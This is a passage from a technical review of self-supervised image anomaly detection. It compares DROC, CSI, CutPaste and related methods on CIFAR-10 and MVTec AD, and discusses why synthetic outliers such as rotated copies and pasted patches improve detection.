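Reducing uniformity helps only up to a limit, because features that have all collapsed to a single point are as far from uniform as possible and cannot be used to detect outliers. *OpenMix* (2023) describes how normal examples and outliers separate poorly when features are too dispersed, while the network maps most outliers into the normal region when features are too compact.

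### The choice of one-class classifier

On DROC features, the choice of one-class classifier makes little difference to the mean score. The OC-SVM with a Gaussian kernel reaches 89.9%, while KDE and a single Gaussian both reach 89.8%. Sohn and colleagues take the single Gaussian's success as a sign that normal features form one compact cloud. This is a reasonable reading, but the comparison would be stronger if it included the single Gaussian's score on plain contrastive features, which should be lower if rotated copies make the cloud compact.

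An OC-SVM with a linear kernel can only draw a flat boundary through the features, so it depends more on the encoder to arrange them well. Its mean is 86.7% on DROC features, 82.2% on plain contrastive features, 80.1% on rotation-prediction features and 62.9% on those of a denoising autoencoder.

The means are similar, but scores on CelebA differ widely. With DROC features, KDE scores 85.6% there and the Gaussian 90.6%. The highest CelebA score, 91.7%, comes from plain contrastive features with the linear OC-SVM, and adding rotated copies reduces it to 88.4%. Whether distribution augmentation helps on CelebA therefore depends on the classifier. Someone with only normal examples couldn't compute AUROC to choose between these options. The single Gaussian is a sensible default in that case, since it has no kernel width to set and was never more than 0.7 points behind the best alternative on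 the other four datasets.

### Small training sets

Collecting thousands of normal images can be hard even when they need no labels. Sohn and colleagues trained encoders on between 50 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the normal class. Encoders trained on just 50 images outperformed raw pixels and the features of an untrained network. DROC matched the ImageNet features with 100 images, while rotation prediction needed 250 and plain contrastive learning needed 1,000. Part of DROC's advantage may come from training on each image in four orientations, which provides more distinct instances to compare.

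Sohn and colleagues trained only the encoder on so few images. They always fitted the one-class classifier to all 5,000 normal images, to compare the features fairly. A factory with only 100 photographs would have to use them for both stages and should expect a lower score. The MVTec defect set has about 241 training images per category, so they cut the images into small patches to get enough training data. DROC detected defective images in this set with an AUROC of 86.5%.

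### Outliers in the training data

The method assumes a checked training set, but a few outliers may slip through. Sohn and colleagues replaced between 0.5% and 10% of the normal training images with unlabelled outliers. Every method got worse as the share rose. Rotation prediction held up better than DROC at 5% and 10%, although it had been weaker on clean data. Kernel classifiers degraded more than the linear OC-SVM or the single Gaussian. They score a new input mainly by the training examples near it, so a stray truck among the horses makes other trucks look normal. The Gaussian is less affected because one truck hardly shifts the mean and covariance of thousands of horses.

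Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, measured the damage from outliers in the training data, using a single Gaussian as the classifier. At 10% contamination on CIFAR-10, DROC fell from 92.1% to 83.6% and rotation prediction from 90.0% to 84.1%. The test is hard because the training outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers, so the detector learns to accept some of the outliers it should flag.

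Their remedy cleans the training data while the encoder is learning:

1. Split the training set into five parts and fit a separate Gaussian to the features of each part.
2. Let each Gaussian score the whole training set and flag the most abnormal examples, up to a fixed percentage.
3. Keep an example only if none of the five flags it.
4. Continue training the encoder on the examples that remain, then clean the full set again with the improved features.
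5. Fit the final one-class classifier to the last cleaned set.

At 10% contamination, this procedure kept the AUROC at 89.9%. With 4% outliers in the training set, it removed about 80% of them and lost fewer than 20% of the normal examples. The procedure still needs a percentage of examples to flag. Yoon and colleagues set it to twice the true share of outliers, which a bank might know for fraud but many users would not. An automatic rule that estimates the share from the scores did almost as well. At 6% contamination, it scored 90.6%, compared with 91.0% using the true share and 85.5% for DROC without the procedure.

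Cleaning only the classifier's data gave 88.5% at the same 6%, so the encoder also benefited from a cleaner set. This seems to conflict with another result from Sohn and colleagues, who trained encoders on contaminated data but fitted the classifier to as few as 50 images known to be normal. In this setup, contrastive encoders improved as the share of outliers rose, presumably because the loss pushed normal images and outliers apart. Rotation prediction still got worse, since it puts an upright horse and an upright truck in the same category. The two findings may be compatible, because automatic cleaning leaves some outliers in the classifier's data and a hand-checked set does not. For someone with a large unfiltered collection, checking 50 images by hand may therefore be more useful than trying to clean the whole set.

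## CSI: rotated copies treated as outliers

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) developed nearly the same training method in *CSI* while Sohn and colleagues were developing DROC. Both methods put rotated copies of normal images into a contrastive loss and push them away from the originals. CSI stands for "contrasting shifted instances", and "shifting transformation" is its term for a distribution augmentation. Unlike Sohn and colleagues, Tack, Mo and colleagues use rotation because they regard a horse on its side as an outlier among upright horses, so a network that learns to tell the two apart should also be better at recognising real outliers. CSI also adds a second loss, which trains the network to predict the rotation, and it scores new images with the output of the projection head, which DROC discards.

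### Two training losses

Earlier work on SimCLR found that using rotation as a view augmentation can harm the features, because the network must then give a horse and the same horse on its side similar features. Tack and colleagues saw the same effect in outlier detection. On CIFAR-10, adding rotation to the view augmentations lowered the mean AUROC from 87.9% to 76.5%, so they used the rotated copies as negatives instead.

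For a batch of B images, let S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ turn an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The first loss is the SimCLR loss over all the turned copies at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con-SI}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}\left(\bigcup_{k=0}^{3}\{S_k(x_1),\dots,S_k(x_B)\}\right).$$

Treating rotated copies as outliers gives essentially DROC's loss with a larger batch. Tack and colleagues' published code puts 128 photographs in a batch, which become 512 instances and 1,024 views. Each view has one positive and 1,022 negatives, but only six of the negatives show the same photograph in another orientation. Sohn and colleagues got their best results for DROC with a batch of only 32.

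The second loss is the rotation-prediction loss of Hendrycks and colleagues, averaged over two views of every rotated image. A linear layer on the encoder's features outputs the rotation probabilities. CSI trains on the unweighted sum of the two losses.

The contrastive loss only requires an upright horse to have different features from the same horse on its side, and that difference can vary between photographs. The rotation-prediction loss uses a linear layer, so the network needs features that separate all upright horses from all sideways ones in the same way. This gives upright horses something in common, even though the contrastive loss keeps pushing their features apart.

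### A score from direction and length

CSI has no separately fitted one-class classifier. Let z(x) = g(f(x)) be the output of the projection head before the method scales it to length one. The basic score multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training example by the length of the new vector:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x)=\max_{m}\ \frac{z(x)^{\top}z(x_m)}{\|z(x)\|\,\|z(x_m)\|}\cdot\|z(x)\|.$$

Suppose a new horse has a vector of length 20 and a similarity of 0.9 to the closest training horse, which gives it a score of 18. A truck with the same similarity but a vector of length 12 scores only 10.8. Other one-class classifiers in this literature usually use features of length one, so they would have to treat these two images alike.

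The full score repeats the comparison in all four orientations and adds the rotation classifier's output:

$$s_{\text{CSI}}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{3}\left[\lambda_k\,s_{\text{con}}(S_k(x))+\lambda'_k\,w_k^{\top}f(S_k(x))\right].$$

The first term compares the new image turned by Sₖ with the training images turned the same way. In the second, wₖ holds the linear layer's weights for rotation k, so the term is high when the network strongly recognises the correct rotation. The factors λₖ and λ′ₖ divide each term by its average over the training images, which stops one orientation from dominating the sum. This scaling makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and adds 0.6 points on ImageNet-30, a set of larger photographs in 30 classes.

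Finally, CSI averages the score over random augmentations of the test image. The code uses ten random crops for each of the four rotations, so the network processes each test image 40 times. During training, a crop may cover as little as 8% of the image, but Tack and colleagues fix the area at 54% at test time because very small crops make the score noisier.

The detector still has to store vectors for its nearest-neighbour search, but it needs few of them. Tack and colleagues grouped the training vectors into clusters and kept only the cluster centres. When the number of centres was 1% of the training set, or about 50 per orientation for a CIFAR-10 class, the mean AUROC fell from 94.3% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.6% to 91.1% on ImageNet-30.

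One reason may be that the length of the vector accounts for much of the detector's performance. Without the rotation classifier's term, similarity alone gives 90.1% on CIFAR-10, length alone gives 92.7% and their product gives 93.3%. On ImageNet-30, the figures are 83.2%, 88.6% and 89.3%. A detector that used only length would need no stored training examples.

### Why normal examples have longer vectors

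The contrastive loss depends only on the angles between vectors, yet their length also carries information. Tack and colleagues suspect that training lengthens the vectors because this is an easy way to reduce the angle between two views. For example, two vectors of length 2 whose tips are 1 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.875. If both grow to length 4 and their tips stay 1 apart, the similarity rises to 0.969.

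Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give a more exact account. Stretching a vector leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the vector and points at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras, a sideways step of size s takes a vector of length L to length

$$\sqrt{L^2+s^2}\ \ge\ L.$$

A vector of length 3 that takes a step of size 1 at right angles to itself ends up with length 3.16. Such a step never shortens the vector, so the vectors that training moves most often should grow the most. Normal examples, unlike outliers, resemble the images in those updates.

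Experiments support this account. In one simulation by Draganov and colleagues, the first class supplied about half the data, the second a quarter, and so on, and the more frequent classes ended up with longer vectors. They also trained a SimCLR network on CIFAR-10. Unseen CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and CIFAR-100 images had much shorter ones. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the much shorter vectors. Tack and colleagues had already found that the gap in vector length between these two datasets widens as training continues.

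The derivation treats every vector as free to move independently, but in a real network one set of weights produces all the vectors, and they can shrink during training. The derivation also doesn't bound the length of an outlier's vector, a question that Draganov and colleagues leave open. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the pattern can reverse in other kinds of network, where natural outlier images often have longer features than ImageNet images do, and suggests that detectors based on length may need special training. CSI's score therefore depends on its contrastive training and may not work on features from another source.

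### Results on single classes

Tack and colleagues ran the one-vs-rest test on three datasets with a ResNet-18. They compared CSI mostly with detectors that learn to recognise transformations. These include GOAD, which extends the idea to non-image data, and Hendrycks and colleagues' detector, which predicts rotations and shifts of position.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 superclasses | ImageNet-30 |
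|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 64.8 | – | – |
| Classifier of 72 transformations | 86.0 | 78.7 | – |
| GOAD | 88.2 | 74.5 | – |
| Prediction of rotation and position | 90.1 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| The same, with attention and resizing | – | – | 85.7 |
| CSI | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

The choice of network does not explain CSI's lead. When Tack and colleagues retrained two of the older methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18, the one that predicts rotation and position scored 89.8% and GOAD scored 85.1%. The lead is widest on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, each of which mixes several kinds of object. CSI beats the older methods on all 20.

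The AUROC is well below average for some pairs of classes. With cats as the normal class, it is 86.4% over all outliers but only 67.0% when the outliers are dogs. Results can also depend heavily on which of two classes is normal and therefore used for training. A detector trained on cars separates them from trucks with an AUROC of 95.0%, while one trained on trucks reaches only 72.3% against cars.

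### Gains from training and gains from averaging

Part of CSI's improvement comes from its 40 passes per image and its combined score. Two ablations on CIFAR-10, one varying the training loss and the other the score, let us separate this part from the gain from training.

| Training loss | Score | Test-time averaging | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | Similarity × length | Yes | 87.9 |
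| Rotation classification only | Rotation classifier | Yes | 88.6 |
| Contrast with rotated copies | Similarity × length, all rotations | Yes | 91.6 |
| Both losses | Similarity × length | No, single view | 91.3 |
| Both losses | Similarity × length, all rotations | Yes | 93.3 |
| Both losses | Rotation classifier | Yes | 93.8 |
| Both losses | Full CSI score | Yes | 94.3 |

Contrasting rotated copies raises the AUROC from 87.9% to 91.6%, and adding the classification loss raises it to 94.3%, but the detection score changes along with the loss at each step. Rows that share a score give a cleaner comparison. Adding the classification loss improves the contrastive score's AUROC from 91.6% to 93.3%. Adding the contrastive loss improves the rotation classifier's much more, from 88.6% to 93.8%. A rotation classifier is evidently a good detector when its encoder is also trained with a contrastive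 loss.

The fully trained network scores 91.3% from a single view, 3.4 points above plain SimCLR. The SimCLR figure already includes averaging, so the gain must come from training. The extra views and the second part of the score add the remaining 3.0 points. The full score reaches 92.2% with one random crop in each orientation, which takes four passes. Ten crops per orientation raise it to 94.1%, and fixing the crop size adds the last 0.2 points.

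DROC scored 92.5% from one view of each image, 1.2 points more than CSI scores from a single view. Sohn and colleagues found that test-time augmentation improved DROC only marginally, so they combined several networks instead. Five networks trained with different sets of copies reached 94.4%, and 25 reached 94.6%. CSI gets 94.3% from one network. Training 25 networks takes 25 times as much compute as training one, but the ensemble needs fewer passes per test image than CSI's 40. DROC also benefited from settings chosen with labelled CIFAR-10 outliers. The scores of 94.3% for CSI and 92.5% for DROC are therefore weak evidence of which method learns better features.

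On the CIFAR-100 superclasses, CSI scores 89.6% and DROC 86.5%. CSI's score drops to 87.4% with four passes, so averaging accounts for most of this gap too. The largest difference is on household furniture, where CSI scores 91.8% and DROC 73.4%. Rotation prediction also did well on that class, so CSI's classification loss is a likely reason for the difference.

### Why do rotated negatives help?

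Tack and colleagues explain the benefit of rotated copies by treating them as stand-ins for outliers, while Sohn and colleagues argue that the copies make the upright images' features spread less uniformly over the sphere, which leaves room for outliers elsewhere on it.

Some direct evidence supports the outlier explanation. Tack and colleagues tried six transformations as negatives. Rotation and shuffling the parts of an image helped most, and a plain contrastive detector also flagged copies made with these two most reliably.

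Mirror images are a problem for the outlier explanation. Sohn and colleagues got 90.7% on CIFAR-10 with flipped copies as the only added negatives, compared with 89.0% for plain contrastive learning. Yet a mirrored horse is an ordinary horse, so it cannot stand in for an outlier. The gain is about half of what rotation brings, and it may come partly from removing flipping from the view augmentations in this run.

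Their experiment with randomly rotated images is a harder test, because when normal photographs already appear at every angle, a rotated copy is also normal. Rotation-prediction features fell to 60.7% on such data, while DROC kept 92.4%, almost the same as on upright images. The drop for rotation prediction is expected, since *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) proves that a rotation classifier fails completely as a detector when every rotated or shifted normal image is also normal. The classifier can only give each angle the same probability, so every normal example gets the worst possible score.

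DROC reached 92.4%, so rotated negatives can help even when they are not outliers. CSI might do worse on the same data because half of its loss is rotation prediction. On photographs of textures, which look much the same at any angle, rotated copies made CSI worse than plain SimCLR.

Sohn and colleagues present both experiments as evidence against the outlier explanation, but the results are also hard to reconcile with their own explanation. If normal horses appear at every angle, their features should fill the regions that the rotated copies would otherwise have taken, leaving no room for trucks. The AUROC should then drop, unless the one-class classifier learns from upright images only. Mirror images raise the same difficulty, because the network cannot distinguish a flipped photograph of a horse from an original and so cannot keep the flipped copies in a separate region.

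The argument about room also concerns only the directions of the vectors. Sohn and colleagues found that, with large batches, the head output of a plain contrastive network was barely better than chance, but Tack and colleagues got 87.9% from theirs with a batch of 512. Tack and colleagues used a much shallower head and also kept the lengths of the vectors, which Sohn and colleagues had removed. Even if normal features point in every direction, outliers can still be distinguished by their shorter vectors.

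Replacing the rotated copies with real outliers would test the first explanation more directly. Tack and colleagues tried using images from outside the normal data as extra negatives, and detection got worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss, which also forces the network to tell the outside images apart. But the loss does the same with rotated copies without making detection worse.

If rotated copies were sufficient as outliers, the loss would not need to push normal examples away from each other. *Anomalies, Representations, and Self-Supervision* (2023) applies this reasoning to particle physics. It creates anomaly-like copies of ordinary collision events and describes a variant of the loss that does not push the ordinary events apart.

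Lunardi and colleagues tested a related idea on photographs. They kept the same rotated copies and changed only which images the loss pulls together. In one version, all the upright images formed one group and all the rotated copies another, as in a simple division into normal examples and outliers. The AUROC was 86.5% on CIFAR-10 and 58.2% on cats against dogs, compared with 92.2% and 88.1% for the ordinary contrastive loss. Giving each rotation its own group raised the AUROC to 92.5% and 89.2%. The network evidently has to keep the rotated copies apart from each other as well as from the normal images. Compact normal features are not enough, since the two-group version also pulled the normal images together.

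Rotated images can still be useful as explicit outliers under a different loss. In *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling*, Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues (2022) trained a network to assign two views of a normal image to the same learned category. For rotated images, which served as negatives, they trained it to spread its output evenly over all 4,096 categories. This loss does not push normal images apart, so the rotated copies cannot help by reducing class collision, yet the negatives improved detection considerably. However, some of the best results used rotated ImageNet pictures, so the network was not trained on normal examples alone. The most useful negatives kept an image's low-level statistics, such as its colours and edges, but changed its content.

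That finding suggests a third explanation, which fits more of the evidence than the other two. As in rotation prediction, the network must represent shape and layout to separate a photograph from its rotated copy, and this should also help it recognise a truck. Mirror images and randomly rotated photographs also require the network to represent shape and layout, whether or not the copies count as normal.

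Tack and colleagues also trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes without labels and then fitted a linear classifier to the features. Its accuracy was 90.5% with plain SimCLR and 90.2% with CSI, so rotated negatives had not made the features better in general. This test measures how well the features separate the normal classes from each other, and a feature that helps to recognise outliers may not help with that.

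The explanations imply different choices of transformation. If the copies must resemble outliers, transformations that produce ordinary-looking images can't supply useful negatives. The results with mirror images suggest that such transformations can still help, at least when the loss is purely contrastive.

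## CutPaste: learning to spot pasted patches

A factory defect is usually a small, local fault in an object of the right class. Most of a photograph of a scratched metal nut, for example, looks like a photograph of an undamaged one. In the one-vs-rest tests on CIFAR-10, by contrast, outliers are objects of a different class. To detect defects, *CutPaste* (Li, Sohn et al., 2021) keeps DROC's two stages but changes the training task. It cuts a patch out of a normal image, pastes it elsewhere in the same image, and trains a network to distinguish altered images from unaltered ones.

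### The MVTec AD dataset

*The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset* (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021) describes MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as screws and pills, and five textures, such as carpet and leather. The test images show 467 flawless items and 1,258 defective ones. The 73 kinds of defect range from scratches and dents to missing parts. Researchers train a separate detector for each category.

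The training sets are small, from 60 images of toothbrushes to 391 of hazelnuts, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. The defects are often small too, and only 2.7% of the pixels in the test set are defective. Bergmann and colleagues damaged the items by hand to imitate faults that occur in industry and photographed them under controlled lighting, so images from a real production line may vary more.

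Rotation prediction works poorly on whole images from this dataset. When Li and colleagues used it to train the encoder, the mean AUROC was 73.1%. The AUROC was 99.1% on toothbrushes, which all lie in roughly the same pose, but only 35.8% on screws, which lie at random angles, and 29.7% on carpet. Scores this far below 50% mean that the detector usually rated defective items as more normal than intact ones. Li and colleagues suspect that a network trained to predict rotations learns about whole objects but little about continuity and repetition, which a crack or a bent wire disrupts.

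### The training task and its loss

The encoder is a ResNet-18 that starts from random weights. Training on a normal image, resized to 256 by 256 pixels, works as follows:

1. Shift the image and vary its colours at random, as view augmentations.
2. Copy a rectangle that covers between 2% and 15% of the image. A square patch would measure between 36 and 99 pixels on a side.
3. Optionally rotate the patch or slightly change its brightness and colours.
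4. Paste the patch over another part of the same image, at a random position.
5. Train the network to label the unaltered image 0 and the altered one 1.

Let p(x) be the probability, according to the network, that x contains a pasted patch, and let CP(x) be the altered copy of x. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for two labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CP}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log\left(1-p(x)\right)-\log p(\text{CP}(x))\right].$$

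If the network gives the original a probability of 0.2 and the altered copy 0.9, the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. The lowest loss a collapsed encoder can reach is 1.39, when both probabilities are 0.5.

CutPaste is a form of augmentation prediction, trained with a classification loss rather than a contrastive one. The loss has no negatives and never compares the features of two images. This avoids class collision, because all normal images share one label and no term pushes their features apart.

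A second version of the task pastes a thin strip, or "scar", instead of the large patch. The strip is 2 to 16 pixels wide and 10 to 25 long, rotated by up to 45 degrees either way, and covers at most 0.6% of the image. The three-way version trains the network to distinguish normal images, images with a large patch and images with a scar. Giving both kinds of altered image the same label lowered the mean AUROC from 95.2% to 94.3%, a small difference given standard errors of about half a point.

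After training, Li and colleagues discard the projection head and score images with a single Gaussian, because the training sets are too small for KDE. The encoder outputs 512 features and no category has that many training images, so even the Gaussian's covariance matrix needs a small correction before it can be inverted. Using a mixture of several Gaussians did not significantly improve the results.

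### Results on whole images

Li and colleagues trained five networks for each of the 15 categories, using the same training settings for every category, and averaged their scores. For comparison, they trained networks to recognise Cutout, which covers a rectangle with grey, and scars filled with a random colour.

| Training task | Textures | Objects | Carpet | Cable | Screw | All 15 categories (mean AUROC, %) |
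|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 62.3 | 78.6 | 29.7 | 85.3 | 35.8 | 73.1 |
| Cutout | 64.9 | 74.5 | 35.3 | 80.2 | 17.6 | 71.3 |
| Scar in a random colour | 92.5 | 81.3 | 92.7 | 78.3 | 11.3 | 85.0 |
| CutPaste, large patch | 91.7 | 90.5 | 67.9 | 87.1 | 54.4 | 90.9 |
| CutPaste, scar | 95.7 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 78.8 | 83.7 | 93.5 |
| CutPaste, three-way | 97.0 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 95.2 |
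| Five three-way networks combined | 97.5 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 96.1 |

The best earlier method trained without outside data, a version of Deep SVDD that works on patches, had reached 92.1%. The three-way result depends little on the exact settings. The mean stayed between 94.8% and 95.5% when Li and colleagues changed the maximum patch size, the strength of the colour change or the length of training. Fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet with the same task raised the AUROC further.

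Of the two weakest categories, the scar helps on screw and hurts on cable. On screws, the large patch is barely better than chance, and the scar brings most of the gain. On cables, the large patch alone scores 87.1%, and adding the scar in the three-way version lowers the score by 6.5 points. Even rotation prediction does better on cables than the three-way version. Combining the patches is reasonable when there are no defective examples to test on, but it can lower accuracy in a particular category.

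DROC's 86.5% on MVTec AD comes from training on small patches, so the gap to 95.2% does not isolate the effect of the training task. Sohn and colleagues scored each patch of 32 by 32 pixels with KDE and used the score of the most abnormal patch for the whole image. In that set-up, rotation prediction reached 86.3%, about the same as DROC, while plain contrastive learning reached 80.2%. Rotation prediction had reached 73.1% on whole images with a Gaussian, so the way an image is scored can evidently matter as much as the training task.

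### Locating the defect

A factory may want to know where a defect is. Li and colleagues first used Grad-CAM, a standard visualisation method, to trace the whole-image score back to the pixels that influenced it. The resulting heatmaps had a pixel-level AUROC of 88.3%, calculated by comparing pairs of sound and defective pixels instead of pairs of images.

Li and colleagues raised the pixel-level AUROC to 96.0% by training on patches. The method crops a small region from a normal image, applies CutPaste inside the crop and trains the network on crops only. At test time, it slides a window over the image in steps of four pixels. With the 32 by 32 pixel window given in the appendix (the main text gives 64), this makes 57 × 57 = 3,249 positions. The method scores the features at each position with a Gaussian, then spreads the scores over the full image by smoothing.

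For objects that always lie in the same pose, Li and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian at each position. A patch of plain background is normal in the corner of a transistor photograph but not where the transistor should be, and a single Gaussian for all positions would give that patch the same score in both places. For textures and objects at random angles, they fit one Gaussian for all positions.

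DROC and rotation prediction also used small patches for localization, which makes this a closer comparison than the one on whole images.

| Training task, on patches | Textures | Objects | All 15 categories (pixel AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contrastive | 73.4 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| DROC | 82.5 | 94.4 | 90.4 |
| Rotation prediction, with head | 86.3 | 96.4 | 93.0 |
| CutPaste, three-way | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

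CutPaste's lead over rotation prediction comes entirely from the textures. On objects, rotation prediction is slightly ahead, even though it used KDE as its classifier and had no separate model for each position. This fits the idea that a network learns about objects by predicting rotations and about surfaces by detecting pasted patches.

A pixel-level AUROC of 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because so few pixels are defective. If 27 of 1,000 pixels are defective, a detector that finds all 27 but raises false alarms on 5% of the others flags about 76 pixels, nearly two thirds of which are sound. AUROC also gives large defects more weight than small ones. Bergmann and colleagues found that the defect outlines were already useless at a false-alarm rate of 30%, yet AUROC covers all rates up to 100%. They recommend measuring performance only at low false-alarm rates and giving each defect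 equal weight.

### Why pasted patches transfer to real defects

Pasted rectangles are crude synthetic outliers that resemble few real defects. Li and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment that help explain why training on them still works.

In the first, Li and colleagues kept the rectangle and changed what filled it. Plain grey gave 71.3%, the mean pixel value 73.9%, a random colour 76.1%, coloured noise 77.8%, and a patch from elsewhere in the image 90.9%. They attribute the rise to the difficulty of the task. A simple filter can find a flat grey rectangle, so a network trained on Cutout may learn little else. A pasted patch has the colours and texture of the normal image, so the network has to detect that it does not continue its surroundings. Results for scars followed the same pattern, rising from 85.0% with a random colour to 93.5% with pasted content.

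About two thirds of the rise comes from the last step. The three earlier steps add between 1.7 and 2.6 points each, with standard errors of about 1.5 points, and on objects the coloured noise does slightly worse than a plain random colour. The last step replaces the coloured patch with a pasted one, which is both harder to spot and more like a real defect. Difficulty cannot fully explain the gain. On a repetitive texture, a patch pasted without a colour change can be almost invisible, yet leaving out the colour change lowered the texture score slightly, from 97.0% to 96.2%. Li and colleagues think the colour change helps on textures by making the task easier.

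The second experiment tested the detectors on artificial defects unseen in training. Li and colleagues put digits, squares, ellipses and hearts on normal images and filled them with random colours or pieces of natural photographs. The three-way detector had a mean AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 81.5% for one trained on Cutout. On digits, the scores were 96.1% and 52.3%. The network had therefore learned to recognise more than rectangles or repeated content. But these defects are all foreign patches with sharp outlines, so the test does not show whether the detector would find a missing screw or a faint stain.

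As a third piece of evidence, Li and colleagues plotted the learned features with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. Normal images, images with large patches, images with scars and real defects mostly formed separate groups. The pasted images hardly overlapped with the real defects, so CutPaste does not work by imitating them closely. The distances between groups in the plot are less informative because t-SNE does not preserve large distances.

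A one-class classifier can detect a real defect even when its features are far from those of the pasted images. Suppose two features describe each image. Normal images lie around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, pasted images lie around (6, 0), and a real defect lies at (0, 5). The network's own classifier would put its boundary about halfway between the two training groups, where the first feature equals 3, so it would classify the defect as normal. A Gaussian fitted only to the normal images flags the defect, because its squared distance from their mean is 25, far larger than that of nearly all normal images. Training on pasted images therefore has to make the features sensitive to irregularities, but the pasted images don't need to have the same features as real defects.

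Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021) provide some support for this account in *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*. They trained a network to mark pasted pixels and used its average output as the image score, without a one-class classifier. This version of CutPaste reached 84.5% on MVTec AD. It was perfect on bottles but close to chance on carpet, at 53.1%, where the three-way detector with a Gaussian scores 93.1%. The network, patch sizes and labels also differed, so the missing second stage may explain only part of the drop.

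In the heatmaps, Li and colleagues found that CutPaste missed or mislocated absent cable strands, upside-down metal nuts, displaced transistors and dyed tiles. Many of these faults leave no visible break in the surface, which fits a detector trained to spot pasted patches. The examples were picked by eye and are too few to establish how common such failures are, and the whole-image scores for metal nuts and transistors are still 99.3% and 95.5%. The limits of the task are clearer on object classes such as those in CIFAR-10, where CutPaste does much worse than rotation prediction.

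### How realistic should synthetic outliers be?

Researchers have since disagreed about whether more realistic imitations of anomalies would help. *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (2021) argues against the sharp edges of pasted patches, because many medical anomalies have no such edges and a network that relies on them may miss a subtle lesion. It instead uses Poisson image editing, which preserves the detail inside a patch but adjusts its colours to match the surroundings at the border.

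Schlüter and colleagues used the same blending in their method, NSA, which takes a patch from one normal image, resizes it and blends it into another. The network then estimates how much each pixel has changed, and the average of these estimates is the image score. NSA reached 97.2% on MVTec AD without a second stage, 12.7 points more than the same kind of network trained on pasted patches. The difference was much larger on chest X-rays, where NSA scored about 93% and pasted patches scored 59.8% for men and 56.2% for women. Since the network was the same, the advantage must come from the synthetic outliers and their labels.

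Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, took nearly the opposite view. They cover irregular regions of a normal image with textures from an unrelated collection. One network learns to restore the original image, and a second compares the restored version with the input to mark the defect. DRÆM reached 98.0% on MVTec AD. Cruder synthetic outliers lowered the score only slightly, to 96.2% with plain colours in place of textures and 96.9% with rectangles in place of irregular shapes. The drop was larger without the restoring network. The second network alone scored 93.9%, which Zavrtanik and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the synthetic outliers. Their later system, *DSR* (Zavrtanik et al., 2022), creates the outliers among the network's features, where their appearance is harder to memorise.

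Schlüter and colleagues reply that realism did matter when DRÆM had to outline the defects. With plain colours, its pixel-level average precision fell from 68.4% to 56.5%. This measure depends on the share of flagged pixels that are really defective, so it is more sensitive to false alarms than AUROC. Crude outliers may be enough for detecting a defective item but not for locating the defect precisely.

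Researchers still disagree about how closely synthetic outliers need to resemble real ones. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) starts from the idea that synthetic outliers work when they resemble the true ones. The review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) treats visual plausibility as less important than whether the learned boundary carries over to real defects. Both CutPaste and NSA patches remain in use. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) trains detectors that combine images and text, and its synthetic outliers include CutPaste for medical images and NSA for industrial ones.

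In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) measured whether synthetic defects made from random noise patterns change an image's features in the same direction as real defects. They tested reusable industrial containers as well as the MVTec AD benchmark. Undamaged containers already show wear and discolouration, which makes real damage harder to pick out. The angle between the two directions of change was 42° for MVTec AD textures, 65° for MVTec AD objects and 73° for one type of container, where 0° would mean the same change and 90° an unrelated one.

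They then trained a simple classifier with the synthetic defects as its only examples of damage. Its AUROC on real defects fell as the angle grew, from 99.5% on the textures to 87% on the objects and 70% on the containers. Three groups are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this result if the classifier depends on real defects resembling the synthetic ones.

DRÆM, DSR and a third detector, SuperSimpleNet, scored between 87% and 90% on the same containers when trained with synthetic defects made from one standard kind of noise. The simple classifier scored 65% when trained on DRÆM's version of these defects. Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that, for the three detectors, synthetic defects apparently need only differ from sound items. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the simple classifier used fixed features from a pretrained network and the detectors have much more elaborate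 designs. Changing the noise pattern made no reliable difference to DRÆM or SuperSimpleNet, but SuperSimpleNet failed, scoring 42%, when Wahyudi and colleagues shrank the synthetic defects to the size of real ones. None of the synthetic defects came close to the real ones in feature space, so the researchers could not test whether realistic imitations would work better.

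## Choosing the augmentation without seeing an anomaly

Rotation prediction is good at detecting objects of a different class and bad at detecting defects, while CutPaste is the opposite. Li and colleagues compared these two tasks and Cutout, the task of recognising a blanked-out rectangle, on both kinds of outlier.

| Training task | CIFAR-10 classes (AUROC, %) | MVTec AD defects (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
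| Rotation prediction | 91.3 | 73.1 |
| CutPaste | 69.4 | 95.2 |
| Cutout | 60.2 | 71.3 |

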